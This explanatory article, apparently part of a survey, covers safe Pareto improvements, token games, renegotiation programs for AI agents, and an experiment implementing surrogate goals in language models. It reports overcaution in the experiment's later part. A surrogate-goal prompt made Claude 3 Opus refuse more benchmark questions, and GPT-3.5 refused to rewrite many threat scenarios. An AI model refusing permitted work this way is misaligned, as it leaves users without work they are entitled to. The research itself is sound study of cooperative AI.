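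Token games can't improve every game. An outcome is efficient if no change would help one agent without hurting another, so a safe Pareto improvement can't change an efficient outcome's payoffs. If agents might reach either of two efficient outcomes with different payoffs, then for each agent mv + b must equal v at two different values of v. This is only possible if m = 1 and b = 0, which leaves every payoff unchanged. In the 60–60 game, the 60–40 and 40–60 splits are both efficient because they use up everything, so no token game can improve it.

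Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by adding an outsider. In the 60–60 game, A and B could write down "lock in" or "wait" instead of binding themselves. Before playing, they sell the outsider a contract that pays 100 if both write "lock in". If the outsider expects this to happen 4 per cent of the time, the contract sells for 4, and A and B get 2 each. If both do write "lock in", they hand the whole 100 to the outsider and keep only the 2. Every payoff is 2 higher than before, so neither has a reason to play differently, and their average payoff rises from 48 to 50.

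The scheme has strict conditions. A and B mustn't commit to a strategy before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to clash. The outsider mustn't influence how they play, and the price has to stay hidden until they have finished. A and B must also keep their promise to hand over the 100, though they would be very tempted to break it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe Pareto improvements were much more common, and larger, when players in token games could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because players could shift the gains from one to the other.

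### Renegotiating after a clash

Choosing an improvement can therefore become another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for program games.

In one example, two AI assistants, A and B, are arranging a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, slot 2 is worth 1 to A's owner and 3 to B's, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

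A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and adds these steps:

1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, run the default.
2. Work out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

The assistants could use this to replace a missed meeting with slot 3. But A might name slot 1 as the improvement while B names slot 2, and they would again fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the improvements it would accept. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes they share.

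A has little to lose by adding slot 3 to its list. B's owner gets 1 from either slot 1 or slot 3, so adding slot 3 gives B no new reason to reject slot 1. If A added slot 2, B could leave slot 1 off its own list and get 3 for its owner. B can reason the same way about A, so both add slot 3 and the meeting takes place.

Each program can also adjust its list to the other program. Suppose A and B would otherwise agree on a lottery worth 2 to A and 0.8 to B. If A always listed slot 3, the rule might choose it instead of the lottery, and A would get 1 less. So A adds only outcomes at least as good for it as the deal it would otherwise reach.

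DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent always expects to do at least as well by extending its list in this way. If all the agents extend their lists, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome:

uᵢ ≥ min uᵢ(a), taken over all efficient outcomes a.

This is roughly what the agent would get by conceding fully to the other side's demands. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each owner.

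The proof allows the agents to be wrong about which programs the others will submit, but it requires that they can read each other's code exactly, recognise renegotiation programs, and know each other's payoffs. They must also be willing to list extra outcomes when doing so doesn't change the payoff they expect, and they must believe that others won't punish them for renegotiating or extending their lists. The picking rule must never leave anyone worse off when every added outcome is at least as good for everyone as the current choice.

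The guarantee is worth less when the other side can demand more. If two agents are dividing 100 and neither can claim more than 60, each is sure of getting 40. If either can claim all 100, the guarantee falls to 0, which is better than conflict only if conflict would leave them with less than 0.

More rounds of renegotiation don't improve the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when the agents can't all get their best outcome, they may end up barely above the bound even if they improve on their deal in every round. This can happen if each agent expects the other to concede nearly everything by the last round, and so makes only tiny concessions of its own.

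### Would agents use these methods, and would they demand more?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off if everyone adopts it, but each agent decides for itself, and one might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a renegotiation program treats programs that won't renegotiate exactly as its default would, so others have no good reason to punish it. An agent that is certain of this never expects to lose by renegotiating. They leave open which plausible conditions would make that certainty mistaken.

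Token games have a similar gap, because agents may not play isomorphic games the same way. People often settle on an equal split, as they did in the bargaining experiment with 12 euros. If a token game rescales only one player's payoffs, the split that was equal may no longer look equal, so the players may make different demands.

Renegotiation can also make agents demand more, as milder punishment did in the last section. Suppose two agents in the 60–60 game know they will renegotiate any clash and each get the guaranteed 40.

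| | B locks in | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in** | 40, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Locking in is now never worse than waiting, and it is better if the other agent waits. If both lock in, each gets 40, less than the average of 48 they would have got without renegotiation. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees each agent only 40 and doesn't limit how boldly it will bargain once it has that protection.

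The protection is more useful to agents that misjudge each other. If each wrongly expects the other to wait, both will lock in with or without the protection, and renegotiation then gives them 40 each instead of nothing. If each would otherwise have lost 950 in a clash, even rare misjudgements could make the protection worth having.

With a surrogate goal, the threatener still loses 1 whenever it carries out a threat, but the target's principal has less to fear from conflict. The principal might therefore be tempted to tell its agent to refuse more often. The threatener would then go back to threatening an attack, so the principal has to leave its agent as willing to give in as before.

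Early commitments could rule out all these methods. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would defect against a copy with an added renegotiation clause. A threatener that had irrevocably committed to attacking anyone who refused its demands could not switch to burning its own resources. In a commitment race, agents might easily make such a commitment before they had heard of surrogate goals.

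On the other hand, an agent can adopt a surrogate goal or a renegotiation clause without knowing what is fair or how strong its rivals are, so it could do this early and settle its demands later. An agent that had already committed might still be able to add either if it was open-minded in the sense of the last section. Neither approach helps if the other side has bound itself to a rule that doesn't allow for the change.

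### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money exactly like a real threat. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas.

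The researchers had trouble getting models to respond sensibly to threats even before adding the surrogate goal. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They wrote more elaborate prompts to correct this, then sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

They compared four methods:

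- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it;
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted;
- three separate prompts, in which the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version;
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

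With the three-step methods, the model that gives the final answer receives only an ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money would do no harm. If the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond to a threat to burn money in the same way as to an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning was the most accurate at matching a model's answers to the two kinds of threat, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an old model, in April 2024. They used 69 scenarios to train it to respond to surrogate threats and the other 32 to test it. Training it on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the stronger GPT-4. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

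A model with a surrogate goal might also try to stop money from burning when nobody is making a threat, such as by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 further scenarios. They roughly estimate that the three-step method changed the models' chance of intervening by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

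The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it had no such effect on GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in these tests.

The models could only give in or refuse, so each response to a real threat had an obvious equivalent for a threat to burn money. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could also run positive advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A real threat may also harm a third party that burning money would not affect.

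No threatener took part in the experiment either, so it doesn't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threats accordingly. The three-step method might be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, because its steps are separate and written in plain language. But an owner could remove the rewriting step as soon as a rival threatened to burn money, so the rival would also need assurance that the owner couldn't change the system.
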